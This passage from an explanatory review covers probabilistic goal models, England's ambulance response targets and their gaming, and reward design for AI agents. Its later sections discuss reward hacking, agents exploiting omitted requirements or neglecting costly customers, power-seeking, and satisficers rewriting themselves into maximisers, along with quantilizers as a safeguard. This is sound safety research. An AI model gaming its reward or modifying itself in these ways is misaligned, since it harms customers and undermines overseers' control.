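Apart from the survey of five paramedics, Cailliau estimated how likely obstacles to the Brussels ambulance service were from personal experience as a volunteer. The computed rate for the top goal, resolving an incident, was 6.20%. According to the thesis, this agrees with the observed rate of "ideal" interventions, presumably those in which nothing goes wrong. This is the closest the thesis comes to checking a prediction against reality, but it doesn't report the observed rate.

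A match with the rate of ideal interventions would also not test the stated goal. Under that goal, an incident is resolved if the crew treats the victim at the scene or takes them to hospital, and a working ambulance service surely does this in far more than 6% of cases.

The computed rate is so low because the model leaves out what crews and dispatchers already do when something goes wrong. For example, the printer for mobilisation orders has a 40% chance of being out of paper, which in the model is enough to leave the incident unresolved. In practice, someone would probably phone the crew. The service would need to add such workarounds to the model before it could compare the computed rate with its records.

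### Can other analysts use it?

The researchers acted as the analysts in their own case studies, so the thesis has little evidence about the method's usability. Paramedics and IBA engineers were able to supply estimates, and the engineers confirmed that ranking risks and choosing countermeasures are major challenges for them.

Cailliau leaves open how easily other analysts could choose countermeasures or interpret the uncertainty measures, and how many mistakes they would make. It is also not known whether the benefits justify the cost of training people and building the models. The evaluation nevertheless concludes that the techniques are "useful and usable in realistic situations", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

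*Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* provides some outside evidence. It applies the 2013 formulas to a plan by InformIT, a small Swedish software company, to move its document processing system to Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. The system's architect and developers supplied the estimates, and most goals fell well short of their required rates.

The study contains mistakes that suggest the formulas are easy to misapply. One goal is to process a document within 4.9 seconds in 95% of cases, and the printed result is 36%. The obstacles to this goal have computed probabilities of 7%, 17% and 17%, which gives a success rate of 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 64%, so the 36% is probably the failure rate. The goal misses its target either way, but a similar mix-up could change whether a goal closer to its target appears to meet it. In another example, about Amazon's storage service,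 the probability of extra management effort is printed as 20.5%, but the formula gives 79.5%.

Some of the estimates may also measure the wrong thing. The developers estimated a 72% probability that the old system's programming interfaces are incompatible with Azure. They could check whether a particular interface is compatible, so the 72% may express their uncertainty rather than a share of cases. If so, it makes no sense to compare the result with a requirement that the goal hold in 95% of cases.

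Two of the three researchers who did the cloud study used obstacles without probabilities in another project. In *Big data analytics architecture design*, Fahmideh and Beydoun (2019) consider 10,800 possible designs for a car maker's data system. They rate the likelihood of each obstacle from "rare" to "almost certain" and its consequences from "insignificant" to "catastrophic", then score the designs with fuzzy numbers. They do this because they consider human judgement often too vague for exact values, especially early in a project.

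Sabetzadeh and colleagues (2011) added probabilities to KAOS goal models for technology qualification, the process of gathering evidence that a new technology will work reliably enough for its intended use. Their work predates the 2012 rules, so it is a related method rather than a test of them. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde note that it has no probabilistic goals and doesn't use different formulas for different types of refinement.

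### Limitations that Cailliau acknowledges

The thesis lists several gaps in the method. The method gives analysts no help in finding probabilistic goals or breaking them down, whereas Letier and van Lamsweerde's equations can help analysts work out what the subgoals should be. It also has no measure of how reliable each component is, so an analyst can't use it to assess what a service would gain by moving a task to a more reliable crew.

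The calculation ignores changes over time and some interactions. For example, when an ambulance breaks down, fewer are left for later calls, which makes other delays more likely. Dynamic fault trees, which extend ordinary fault trees, can represent some dependencies of this kind. Cailliau adds that the method for choosing countermeasures doesn't handle trade-offs between competing soft goals, and that how to apply the approach to deliberate attacks is an open question.

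### Obstacles in machine-learning systems

Recent work on machine learning uses obstacle analysis, but not necessarily with probabilities. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) presents REAL, a framework for systems whose behaviour depends partly on training data. Engineers run the system in many simulated scenarios, group the failures and add each group to a KAOS goal model as an obstacle. They can then change the training data, the trained model, the surrounding software or the requirements.

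Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. The system consistently failed to detect children well enough to brake, so they added "pedestrian size too small" as an obstacle and tested several countermeasures:

- A larger detection model was more accurate but 28% slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians reduced the collision rate from 100% to 0% in normal weather.
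- Software that starts braking gently when the detector is only 30% confident reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs, without any retraining.

REAL doesn't assign probabilities to obstacles or required satisfaction rates to goals, and it doesn't propagate values up the goal model. The 2 in 25 is a share of test runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26%. To work out how often the car would fail to stop for pedestrians in general, an analyst would also need to know how often those pedestrians are children.

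Bennaceur and colleagues plan to stop treating failure as binary. They also say that no practitioners took part in their study, and that they did not design it to show that REAL is better than an ordinary requirements process.

### Two missing comparisons

None of these studies compares a computed rate with the rate later measured in a working system. Cailliau suggests doing this in future work, because a difference between the two could reveal overlooked obstacles. *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services* also calls for comparing the estimated risks with what happens after the move to the cloud.

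Such a test could be quick for an existing service. Measuring a rate of about 93% to within 1 percentage point takes roughly 2,500 independent cases. An ambulance service with 250 incidents a day would have that many after ten days, though covering different seasons would take longer.

The studies also lack a controlled comparison between analysts who have the probabilities and analysts who work from the same goals and obstacles without them. Researchers could compare the countermeasures each group chooses, their cost and how well the resulting systems meet their goals. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much the probabilities improve decisions and how much of the benefit comes from the search for obstacles, as it did at IBA.

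## What happens when a real service is held to a percentage target?

The 14-minute standard in the goal models dates from 1974 and applied only in metropolitan areas, while the limit elsewhere was 20 minutes. A later version in England carried penalties, so its records show how a service changes when managers' jobs depend on reaching a required rate.

### 75% within 8 minutes

The later target covered only category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening. By March 2001, services had to reach 75% of these calls within 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compare results before and after 2002, when the government began publishing a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each service. A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive risked dismissal.

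| Category A calls reached within 8 minutes | 2000–01 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Services that met the 75% target | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| Lowest rate of any service | 42% | 68% |
| Highest rate of any service | 87% | 88% |

The highest rate hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from services that had been further behind. London's rate, for example, rose from about 40% to 75%.

The other UK countries adopted the same target without star ratings, and all of them stayed below 60%. When the Welsh service missed the target, the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, and the service missed those targets as well. This is good evidence that setting a target achieves little by itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the Welsh service also had old vehicles and inflexible shifts.

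Less urgent calls counted for less in the ratings, and the number of English services that reached 95% of them within 14 minutes (19 minutes for rural services) fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 in 2003–04.

### Altered times and reclassified calls

Some of the reported improvement was not real. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares two graphs of response times. In the first, the number of calls declines irregularly as the times get longer. In the second, it jumps at 8 minutes and drops sharply just afterwards, which suggests that staff recorded some late arrivals as on time.

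The Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate at the time, tested for such jumps. It used the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict how many should fall between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the records. It found that staff had "corrected" times in about a third of services, but estimated that this added at most 6 percentage points to a service's rate. The lowest rate among the services rose by 26 points, so altered times can't explain most of the improvement.

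That estimate doesn't cover changes in which calls counted as category A. The share of emergency calls in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Suppose a service reaches 700 of 1,000 category A calls in time, then moves 67 of the late ones to a lower category. Its rate rises from 70% to 75% (700/933), although no ambulance arrived sooner.

Staff at many services alleged that this happened, but the commission found firm evidence at only one. In 2006 a government audit found that 6 of 31 services had recorded times inaccurately, and that some had reclassified calls afterwards. In Wiltshire, control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, even though the commission had already found the service to be one of the worst offenders.

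Someone who knows only that a service has met its target therefore can't tell whether it is doing well, neglecting what isn't measured, meeting the target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, or hiding a failure. Bevan and Hood consider this a general problem with targets. It also affects analysts who take obstacle rates from a service's records, because staff have the most reason to alter the figures used to judge their managers.

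### The change to averages and percentiles in 2017

By 2017 about half of all emergency calls had an 8-minute target. England as a whole had begun to miss it in 2014, according to NHS England (2014), the body that runs the health service there. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from its medical director, Bruce Keogh, to the health secretary, gives several reasons for replacing the target:

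- The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived. For a quarter of patients who needed hospital treatment, this was a vehicle that couldn't take them there, often a motorbike.
- Dispatchers often sent several vehicles to one patient to stop the clock. Partly because of this, one in four ambulances turned back before reaching the scene.
- The other half of calls had no national target, and in some services their response times had doubled in two years.

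The new standards cover every call:

| Category | Share of calls | Average response time | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | 8% | 7 min | 15 min |
| 2, emergency | 48% | 18 min | 40 min |
| 3, urgent | 34% | none | 120 min |
| 4, less urgent | 10% | none | 180 min |

In categories 2 to 4, if a patient goes to hospital, the clock now stops only when the vehicle that takes them arrives.

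The 90th percentile is the time within which ambulances reach 90% of calls, so limiting it to 15 minutes is the same as requiring them to reach 90% of calls within 15 minutes. Only the average differs from the old kind of target, and Keogh wanted it "so every response is counted".

*Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) reports a two-phase evaluation of the reform. In the first phase, dispatchers had up to about 4 minutes, instead of 1, to assess all but the most urgent calls before the clock started. Of 30 indicators, 23 improved relative to services that kept the old rule. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change would free more than 10,000 vehicle responses a week across England.

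In the second phase, three services tried new call categories. No other service used comparable categories, so Turner and colleagues could say only that the new system was different, not whether it was better or worse.

Keogh called the evidence "comprehensive and compelling", but the controlled comparison tested the extra time for assessing calls, not the switch to averages and percentiles, which a group of experts and patient representatives had recommended. The trial also set no required rates for categories 2 to 4, so it couldn't show how services would behave once they had to meet them.

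In June 2026 the average response time for category 1 was 8 minutes 5 seconds and the 90th percentile was 14 minutes 25 seconds, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). England has met the 15-minute standard for the 90th percentile in every month since December 2024, but has not met the 7-minute standard for the average since April 2021. A heatwave slowed responses in June, according to *National Ambulance Data* (2026) from the Association of Ambulance Chief Executives (AACE). But even in March, the best month for almost a year, the average was 7 minutes 46 seconds.

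The average standard was harder to meet than the percentile standard from the start. In the 2017 trial, the three services had category 1 averages of 7:10 to 7:19 minutes and 90th percentiles of 12:05 to 12:55. All three would have met the percentile standard with more than 2 minutes to spare, but none would have met the average standard.

Category 2 is much further from its standard. The NHS Alliance's *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) gives an average response time of 29 minutes 13 seconds for May 2026, against a standard of 18 minutes and a temporary target of 30. The average has improved from nearly 33 minutes in November 2025, which NHS Providers noted was already almost 10 minutes faster than a year before.

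### What a threshold rate leaves out

A threshold rate is a required satisfaction rate for a goal with a fixed limit. Suppose four services each receive 1,000 calls and reach 950 of them within 14 minutes. They all have the same satisfaction rate, but they differ in other ways:

| | Ordinary service | Service with very long waits | Service that fails one rural area | Service that is always slow |
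|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the 950 calls within the limit | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min | 13 min |
| Time for the 50 late calls | 16 min | 90 min | 16 min | 16 min |
| **Share within 14 minutes** | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Share within 30 minutes** | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| **90th percentile** | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min | 13 min |
| **Average** | 8.4 min | 12.1 min | 8.4 min | 13.2 min |
| **Share within 14 minutes in the rural area** | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |

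A threshold rate doesn't measure how badly the failing cases fail, as in the earlier comparison of late ambulances with ones that never arrived. Holding a service to such a rate can also distort decisions. Suppose the limit is 8 minutes and an ambulance is 3 minutes away from two callers, one who has waited 9 minutes and one who has waited 4. A second ambulance will reach whoever is left in 20 minutes. If the dispatcher sends the first ambulance to the caller who has waited longer, the response times are 12 and 24 minutes, and both calls miss the target. If the dispatcher sends it to the other caller, the times are 7 and 29 minutes, and one call meets the target. The second choice gives a better rate but increases the longest wait from 24 minutes to 29.

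Failures can also be concentrated in one group. In the table, the rural area has 100 of the 1,000 calls, and 50 of them are late. A service could have met the old 75% target even if a quarter of all calls came from places that ambulances never reached in time. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some services moved ambulance stations from rural to urban areas. If moving one ambulance to a city means that ambulances reach 30 more city calls in time but 20 fewer rural ones, the overall rate goes up. The problem remained after the reform. East of England Ambulance Service says it is funded to meet the current targets across the region, "not by county or community target".

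The third weakness is that nothing beyond the line counts. The slow service in the table would get no credit for cutting its usual time from 13 minutes to 8, though such an improvement can save lives. A Scottish study that Bevan and Hamblin cite found that 6% of people survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital when help came within 14 minutes. It estimated that 8% to 10% would have survived if help had come within 8 or 5 minutes. For other emergencies, Turner and colleagues found little evidence that arrival within 8 minutes improves survival, so the line may matter much less to those patients than it did to the services.

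The required rate is also a threshold, so a service that reached 75% had met its target and gained nothing further on it by reaching 85%. Bevan and Hood argue that services aimed to meet the 75% but not to exceed it. The evidence for this is mixed, since the best services stayed well above 80% throughout.

### Do the remedies work?

A second threshold, such as the 30-minute goal suggested earlier, limits very long waits. Alongside the 8-minute target, England had a target of reaching 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes, or 19 minutes in rural services. An earlier threshold, such as 50% of calls within 8 minutes, would expose the slow service. But each new threshold has the same weaknesses at a different time, and none shows where the late calls come from.

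Publishing the 90th percentile, rather than only whether it is within the limit, also shows that a service is slow. It doesn't show the 90-minute waits in the table, because they affect only 5% of calls. There were 82,666 category 1 incidents in May 2026, so the slowest 8,300 or so responses could have taken any amount longer without changing the percentile.

The average response time counts every minute of every response, so it is higher both for the slow service and for the one with very long waits. But short waits can still offset long ones, and the average wouldn't help the dispatcher choose between the two callers, since it is 18 minutes whichever caller is served first.

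The rural failures show up only if each group has its own required rate. The original standard set different limits for metropolitan and other areas, but a separate limit for a whole rural service doesn't protect a remote district within it. Rates for small districts are also unreliable. If a district has 20 calls a month and a true rate of 97%, it will miss a 95% requirement by chance in about one month in eight. Somebody also has to choose the groups, and failures can still affect a group that nobody chose, such as people who call at night. The worst-state definition of a satisfaction rate would reveal those failures only if the model's states distinguished those callers.

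An analyst can add further thresholds or group rates to a goal model as probabilistic goals, each with its own obstacle estimates. To calculate an average or a percentile, the analyst needs the distribution of response times, and so must use Letier and van Lamsweerde's quality variables rather than a single probability for each obstacle.

Using averages also gives staff less reason to alter recorded times. If 50 of 1,000 calls just miss the threshold and staff take 30 seconds off each, the percentage that meets it rises by 5 points, while the average falls by only 1.5 seconds. But staff can still improve an average by moving slow calls to another category. Bevan and Hood recommend independent data audits, in-person inspections and some unpredictability in how assessors check performance.

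Bevan and Hamblin also want services to measure results for patients, such as how often crews restart the heart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve and this rate doesn't, somebody should investigate why. England now publishes some such measures, but *Written evidence (AES0028)*, which Wankhade, Murphy and Heath submitted to a House of Lords committee, says that response times still dominate the assessment of ambulance services.

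## How could a graded goal serve as an objective for an AI agent?

English ambulance services changed how they worked once their managers' jobs depended on a response rate. A developer can use a rate similarly with an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards an objective, such as handling a customer's refund from the first message to the payment. The developer scores the agent's work and trains it to get higher scores.

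The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that the agent receives after a step, and the standard objective is to find the policy π with the highest value

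V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a broader definition, in which an objective can be any function that assigns a number to each possible sequence of states. A temporal-logic goal fits this definition if the number is 1 when the sequence satisfies the goal and 0 when it doesn't.

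### From forecast to reward

The computed satisfaction rate in a goal model is a forecast for an analyst. An overlooked obstacle makes it somewhat too high. Such an error may lead the analyst to choose a bad design, but it doesn't itself change how the system performs. When the same number is used as a reward, training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour raises it, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the formula (reward hacking). For example, if the formula omits a requirement, the agent can violate that requirement without lowering its reward.

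A reward also doesn't fully determine what a trained agent will do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, point out that rewards adjust an agent's neural network during training, but don't ensure that the agent will keep pursuing reward in unfamiliar situations. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) builds on this point to argue for limiting how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Comparing reward formulas can therefore show which behaviour each one favours, but not how a trained agent will behave with certainty.

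### Two refund agents

Suppose each refund request, or ticket, has four requirements: check that the customer is entitled to a refund, pay the right amount, pay it into the right account, and send a confirmation. Agent A meets all four on 80% of tickets and none on the rest. Agent B always meets three of them but always pays into the wrong account.

The strictest reward is 1 if the agent meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of full success:

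E[R] = P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃ and S₄)

A weighted sum gives credit for each requirement separately, with weights that add up to 1:

E[R] = w₁P(S₁) + w₂P(S₂) + w₃P(S₃) + w₄P(S₄)

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 0.80 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Weight of 0.1 for the account, 0.3 for each of the others | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Product of the four separate rates | 0.41 | 0 |

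Agent A scores 0.80 whatever the weights are, and agent B scores 1 minus the weight of the account. B therefore scores higher than A whenever that weight is below 0.2, even though B never completes a refund.

The product in the last row is wrong for A because A's failures coincide, like those of the pump motor and the valve that shared a power supply. An estimate of 0.41 would be too low as a forecast, but using the product as a reward would also favour a worse agent. For example, an agent C that fails each requirement on a different 10% of tickets completes only 60% of refunds, which is fewer than A. The product of its rates is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, so training on the product would favour C over A.

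Partial credit helps an agent learn. Under the strict reward, B gets 0 on every ticket, so its rewards don't indicate that three of its four steps are right. If it tries the right account once in 1,000 tickets, it has to handle about 1,000 tickets on average before its first reward. Like the ambulance targets, the strict reward treats all failures alike, so a developer who thinks paying a stranger is worse than ignoring a ticket has to add a penalty for it.

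### The probability of satisfying a formula

Instead of designing rewards by hand, a developer can write the goal φ as a temporal-logic formula and look for the policy that is most likely to satisfy it:

maximise P(φ) over all policies π

For a single refund with a deadline, this is the same as the strict reward. The formula makes it easier to state requirements about the order of steps, such as "no payment until the agent has checked the customer's entitlement".

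Discounting rewards changes the objective. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard algorithms give a reward of γᵏ for reaching the target at step k, instead of 1. With γ = 0.9, a careful procedure that succeeds 95% of the time after 10 steps has an expected reward of 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.33. A hasty one that succeeds 60% of the time after 2 steps has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. The agent would learn the hasty procedure, even though speed is not part of the goal. Alur and colleagues had earlier proved that no translation into discounted rewards avoids this problem in general.

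### A required rate as a constraint

A required satisfaction rate can also limit the choice of policies while the agent optimises something else, such as cost:

minimise E[cost] subject to P(φ) ≥ 0.95

*Motion Planning with Safety Constraints and High-Level Task Specifications* (2015) uses this form for robots and allows upper limits on several other costs.

Suppose the refund agent can use a careful procedure that costs £3 and succeeds 99% of the time, or a quick one that costs £1 and succeeds 90% of the time. The cheapest policy that meets the constraint uses the careful procedure on a random five in nine tickets. It succeeds on exactly 95% of tickets and costs an average of £2.11 per ticket. If the agent can tell in advance which tickets will be expensive, it can save more by neglecting those. The failures may then fall on one group of customers, as they did with ambulance targets.

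Another difficulty is that the constraint has no solution if agents A and B are the only policies available, because neither reaches 95%. It then gives no reason to prefer A.

### Nearness to the target

Signal temporal logic applies temporal formulas to measured quantities, and it has a measure called robustness, written ρ, for how far a formula is from the border between satisfied and violated. A positive value means satisfied and a negative one means violated. The basic rules are:

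- ρ(x ≥ c) = x − c
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(φ or ψ) = the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(□φ) = the lowest value of ρ(φ) over the time window
- ρ(◊φ) = the highest value of ρ(φ) over the time window

If a refund must take at most 48 hours, one that takes 50 hours has a robustness of −2 and one that takes 100 hours has −52. An agent rewarded by robustness can therefore increase its reward by being less late, even if it is always late, whereas a pass/fail reward would be the same for every late refund.

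But an average of robustness values also rewards the agent for beating the deadline by a wide margin. Suppose one agent always pays after 40 hours, for an average of +8. Another pays after 2 hours on 90% of tickets and after 100 hours on the rest, for an average of 0.9 × 46 − 0.1 × 52 = +36.2. The second agent scores higher although it misses one deadline in ten. If the developer counts every positive value as 0, the averages become 0 and −5.2, so the first agent scores higher.

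Requirements with different units cause another problem. If the amount must also be correct to within £1, the rule for "and" compares pounds with hours, so somebody has to choose a scale for each. There is also no natural way to measure how close a payment to the wrong account is to being correct.

In *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015), the user sets a penalty for each kind of violation, and a planner finds the robot's best route under those penalties. This avoids the problem of units, but the ranking then depends on the user's penalties, just as the ranking of A and B depends on the weights.

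### Goals that can be met only in part

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, combine several of these objectives by ranking them. Their program first finds the policies with the highest probability of completing the task. Among those, it keeps the ones with the highest expected progress, and from these it picks the one with the lowest expected cost. It measures progress by how much closer the agent gets to completion in a diagram of the steps remaining in the task's formula.

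The order matters because, as Lacerda and colleagues note, maximising progress alone can lead to a policy that gets close to completion but has no chance of finishing, as with agent B. Their ranking compares the probability of success first, so A beats B, and uses progress only to choose between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that has to visit three rooms in an office and avoid a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9, so the robot's chance of completing the task is at most 0.9³ = 0.729. One direct route carries a 20% risk of ending up at the fire exit, so the robot takes a detour. If it finds a door closed, it goes on to the nearest remaining room, whereas an agent whose only objective was full success would have no reason to continue.

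Because a strict ranking puts cost last, the robot would take a detour of any length to raise its chance of success by a tiny amount. A required rate allows a trade between success and cost, but the designer has to supply the rate. Computation was also slow, taking about 9 minutes for a model with some 10,000 states. Lacerda and colleagues later proposed a different algorithm that handles the three objectives in nested steps. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) also puts the probability of success before cost, but it learns from samples and accepts a small error in both.

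### Can an agent learn these objectives?

Lacerda's program is given the probability that each door is open. A learning agent has to estimate such probabilities by trial and error, and Yang and colleagues proved that this limits what a learning algorithm can guarantee. An algorithm meets the standard they use, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), if after a limited number of observations it is very likely to have a policy close to the best one. The limit on observations may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

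Their explanation uses an agent with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with probability p each time the agent presses it, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which, and until something happens it can only guess. The number of presses needed to choose correctly with probability 1 − δ is at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

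For 90% confidence, this gives 161 presses if p is 1%, 1,609 if it is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if it is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so it can never tell whether it has tried often enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on this problem, the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

A deadline solves this. If the agent has only 14 presses and p is 0.1%, even the right button has only a 1.4% chance of reaching the goal, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most 1.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues proved that a temporal-logic goal has a PAC guarantee exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the agent has met it. "The customer gets the refund within five days" qualifies, but "the customer eventually gets the refund" and "the agent never pays the wrong account" don't. Most goals in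 the ambulance model have deadlines and would qualify too.

Palasamudram and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for goals without a deadline. Their algorithm runs in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it gathers enough data to find a policy with an error of at most 1/2ᵏ, with at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of failure. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.1%, the assumption is true from stage 10 on. Eventually the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so a policy within that error must be the best one. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so only finitely many stages fail.

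This improves on a method Majumdar and colleagues published in 2025, in which bad policies can recur for ever, though less and less often. In benchmark tests, the new algorithm also found the best policies quickly. But the user can't tell when it has reached the decisive stage, because that depends on the same unknown probabilities.

*DARSY* (2026) is a tool that uses data to build a simplified model of a system with unknown dynamics, then computes a policy from the model. It accepts goals whose success becomes certain in finite time, such as reaching a place while avoiding unsafe areas.

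The proofs by Yang and Palasamudram assume a finite set of states and a reliable test for each basic fact in the formula, such as "the money went to the right account". An agent that reads customers' messages often has no such test, so a proof about the formula may have little bearing on the agent's actual work.

### Does "95% is enough" make an agent less extreme?

A required rate seems to give an agent a point at which it can stop. Whether it does depends on where the reward becomes flat. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if it handles at least 95 of its next 100 tickets correctly, and 0 otherwise. If tickets succeed or fail independently, its chance of the reward is:

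| Success rate on each ticket | Chance of at least 95 successes in 100 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.95% |

An agent that succeeds on exactly 95% of tickets misses the reward more than a third of the time, so it gains a lot by raising its success rate. Above 99%, further improvement adds very little to its expected reward, but it always adds something. The agent therefore scores higher by improving even if the only way to improve is to do something harmful that the reward doesn't measure.

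A reward of min(true success rate, 0.95) would stop rising once the agent's true rate reached 95%, but nobody can observe the true rate. If the developer instead caps the observed rate over 100 tickets, an agent with a true rate of 95% scores 0.941 on average, because the cap stops good batches from offsetting bad ones. The agent can therefore still gain almost 0.01 by improving. A small penalty for using time, money or access to other systems could outweigh this gain, though somebody has to set the penalty and decide what it covers.

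A pass mark also affects agents differently depending on how close they are to it. A reader commenting on Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on whether their pupils' test scores pass a threshold. Good teachers are confident of passing, so they can stop teaching to the test, while weak teachers still teach to it to improve their chances. The example assumes that good teachers also care about real learning, but an agent trained only on the reward may have no such motive.

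Even a completely flat reward only makes the agent indifferent between a modest plan that reaches 95% and an extreme one that reaches 99.9%. Adding a penalty to minimise would break the tie, but it would also give the agent a reason to go to extremes to reduce that penalty.

### Satisficing agents

Satisficing, or settling for something good enough, is another way to make an agent stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a satisficer as an agent that picks the first action that scores above some threshold. The hope is that reward hacking takes more searching to discover than the intended behaviour, so an agent that searches less is less likely to discover reward hacking.

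Researchers have turned satisficing into learning rules for problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) and *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) both use a rule that gives each action the value

(share of past trials) × (average reward − aspiration level)

and picks the action with the highest value. If an action is above the aspiration level, trying it more often raises its value, so the agent settles on it. If every action is below the level, the values are negative and trying an action more often lowers its value, so the agent keeps switching.

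*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* shows that the search never settles if the level is too high. For example, if two actions succeed 90% and 85% of the time and the level is 95%, the values balance when the agent uses the worse action in a third of its trials, and it keeps doing so indefinitely. A required rate that no policy can reach would therefore make this agent perform worse than a maximiser, which always looks for the best action.

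The best-known objection to satisficing as a safety measure comes from Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Armstrong considers an agent that accepts any plan expected to produce at least 9 paperclips. If the agent can rewrite its own program, it could meet this target by turning itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would produce at least as many. If the rewriting is easy, this may be the simplest plan available.

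A reader described a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. A contestant gets 8 paperclips after losing a coin toss. After winning, the contestant can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse them, so it expects 9. Another reader replied that an agent that chose its whole strategy before the toss could plan to refuse the 9.

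Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it usually will, because many other plans may also meet the target. The discussion also exposed two meanings of "enough". For x paperclips, they are

min(E[x], 9) and E[min(x, 9)]

A 1% chance of 1,000 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it fully satisfies an agent that uses the first formula. Under the second formula, the same gamble is worth only 0.09, far less than reliably making 9 paperclips. The second agent handles gambles more safely, but it is still a maximiser. As Armstrong notes, it might count its paperclips over and over to become slightly more certain that it has 9.

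Turner and Tadepalli give a more general reason for doubt. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the player can die at once or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. For every set of preferences that makes a maximiser choose death, swapping the value of death with that of either fruit gives two sets that make it survive. They prove similar results for many ways of making decisions, including random choice, so a tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximising. But they count possible preferences without establishing which ones training produces, and developers may train agents towards the less common ones.

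### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes it as an agent that ranks possible actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q. The choice follows a base distribution, for example how likely a person would be to take each action. Ignoring ties, the probability of an action a is

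P(a) = base(a) / q if a is in the top share q, and 0 otherwise

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as high, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If human clerks do something disastrous on one ticket in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses their behavior as its base distribution does so on at most one in 1,000.

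Whether "95% is enough" would meaningfully limit an agent's harm depends on how often people already reach 95%. Suppose an agent picks at random among the procedures that reach 95%, in proportion to how often clerks use them. If 30% of the clerks' procedures reach 95%, the agent is a quantilizer with q = 0.3, and its expected harm is at most 3.3 times the clerks'. If only one procedure in 10,000 does, the limit is 10,000 times, which is almost no protection.

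According to MIRI, quantilizers also partly answer Armstrong's objection that building a maximiser may be a good way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the base distribution and works badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects.

Quantilizers also give weaker protection when an agent makes repeated choices. If a disaster requires two unusual actions in a row, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each action 10 times as likely and the disaster 100 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by quantilizing over whole policies, and gives an efficient algorithm. It assumes that hidden harm is a sum of penalties from individual steps, so it doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

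Carey adds that quantilizing is best only under certain assumptions about what the score leaves out. If hidden losses could be unlimited but hidden gains could not, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximising may be better. If both hidden losses and hidden gains could be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee.

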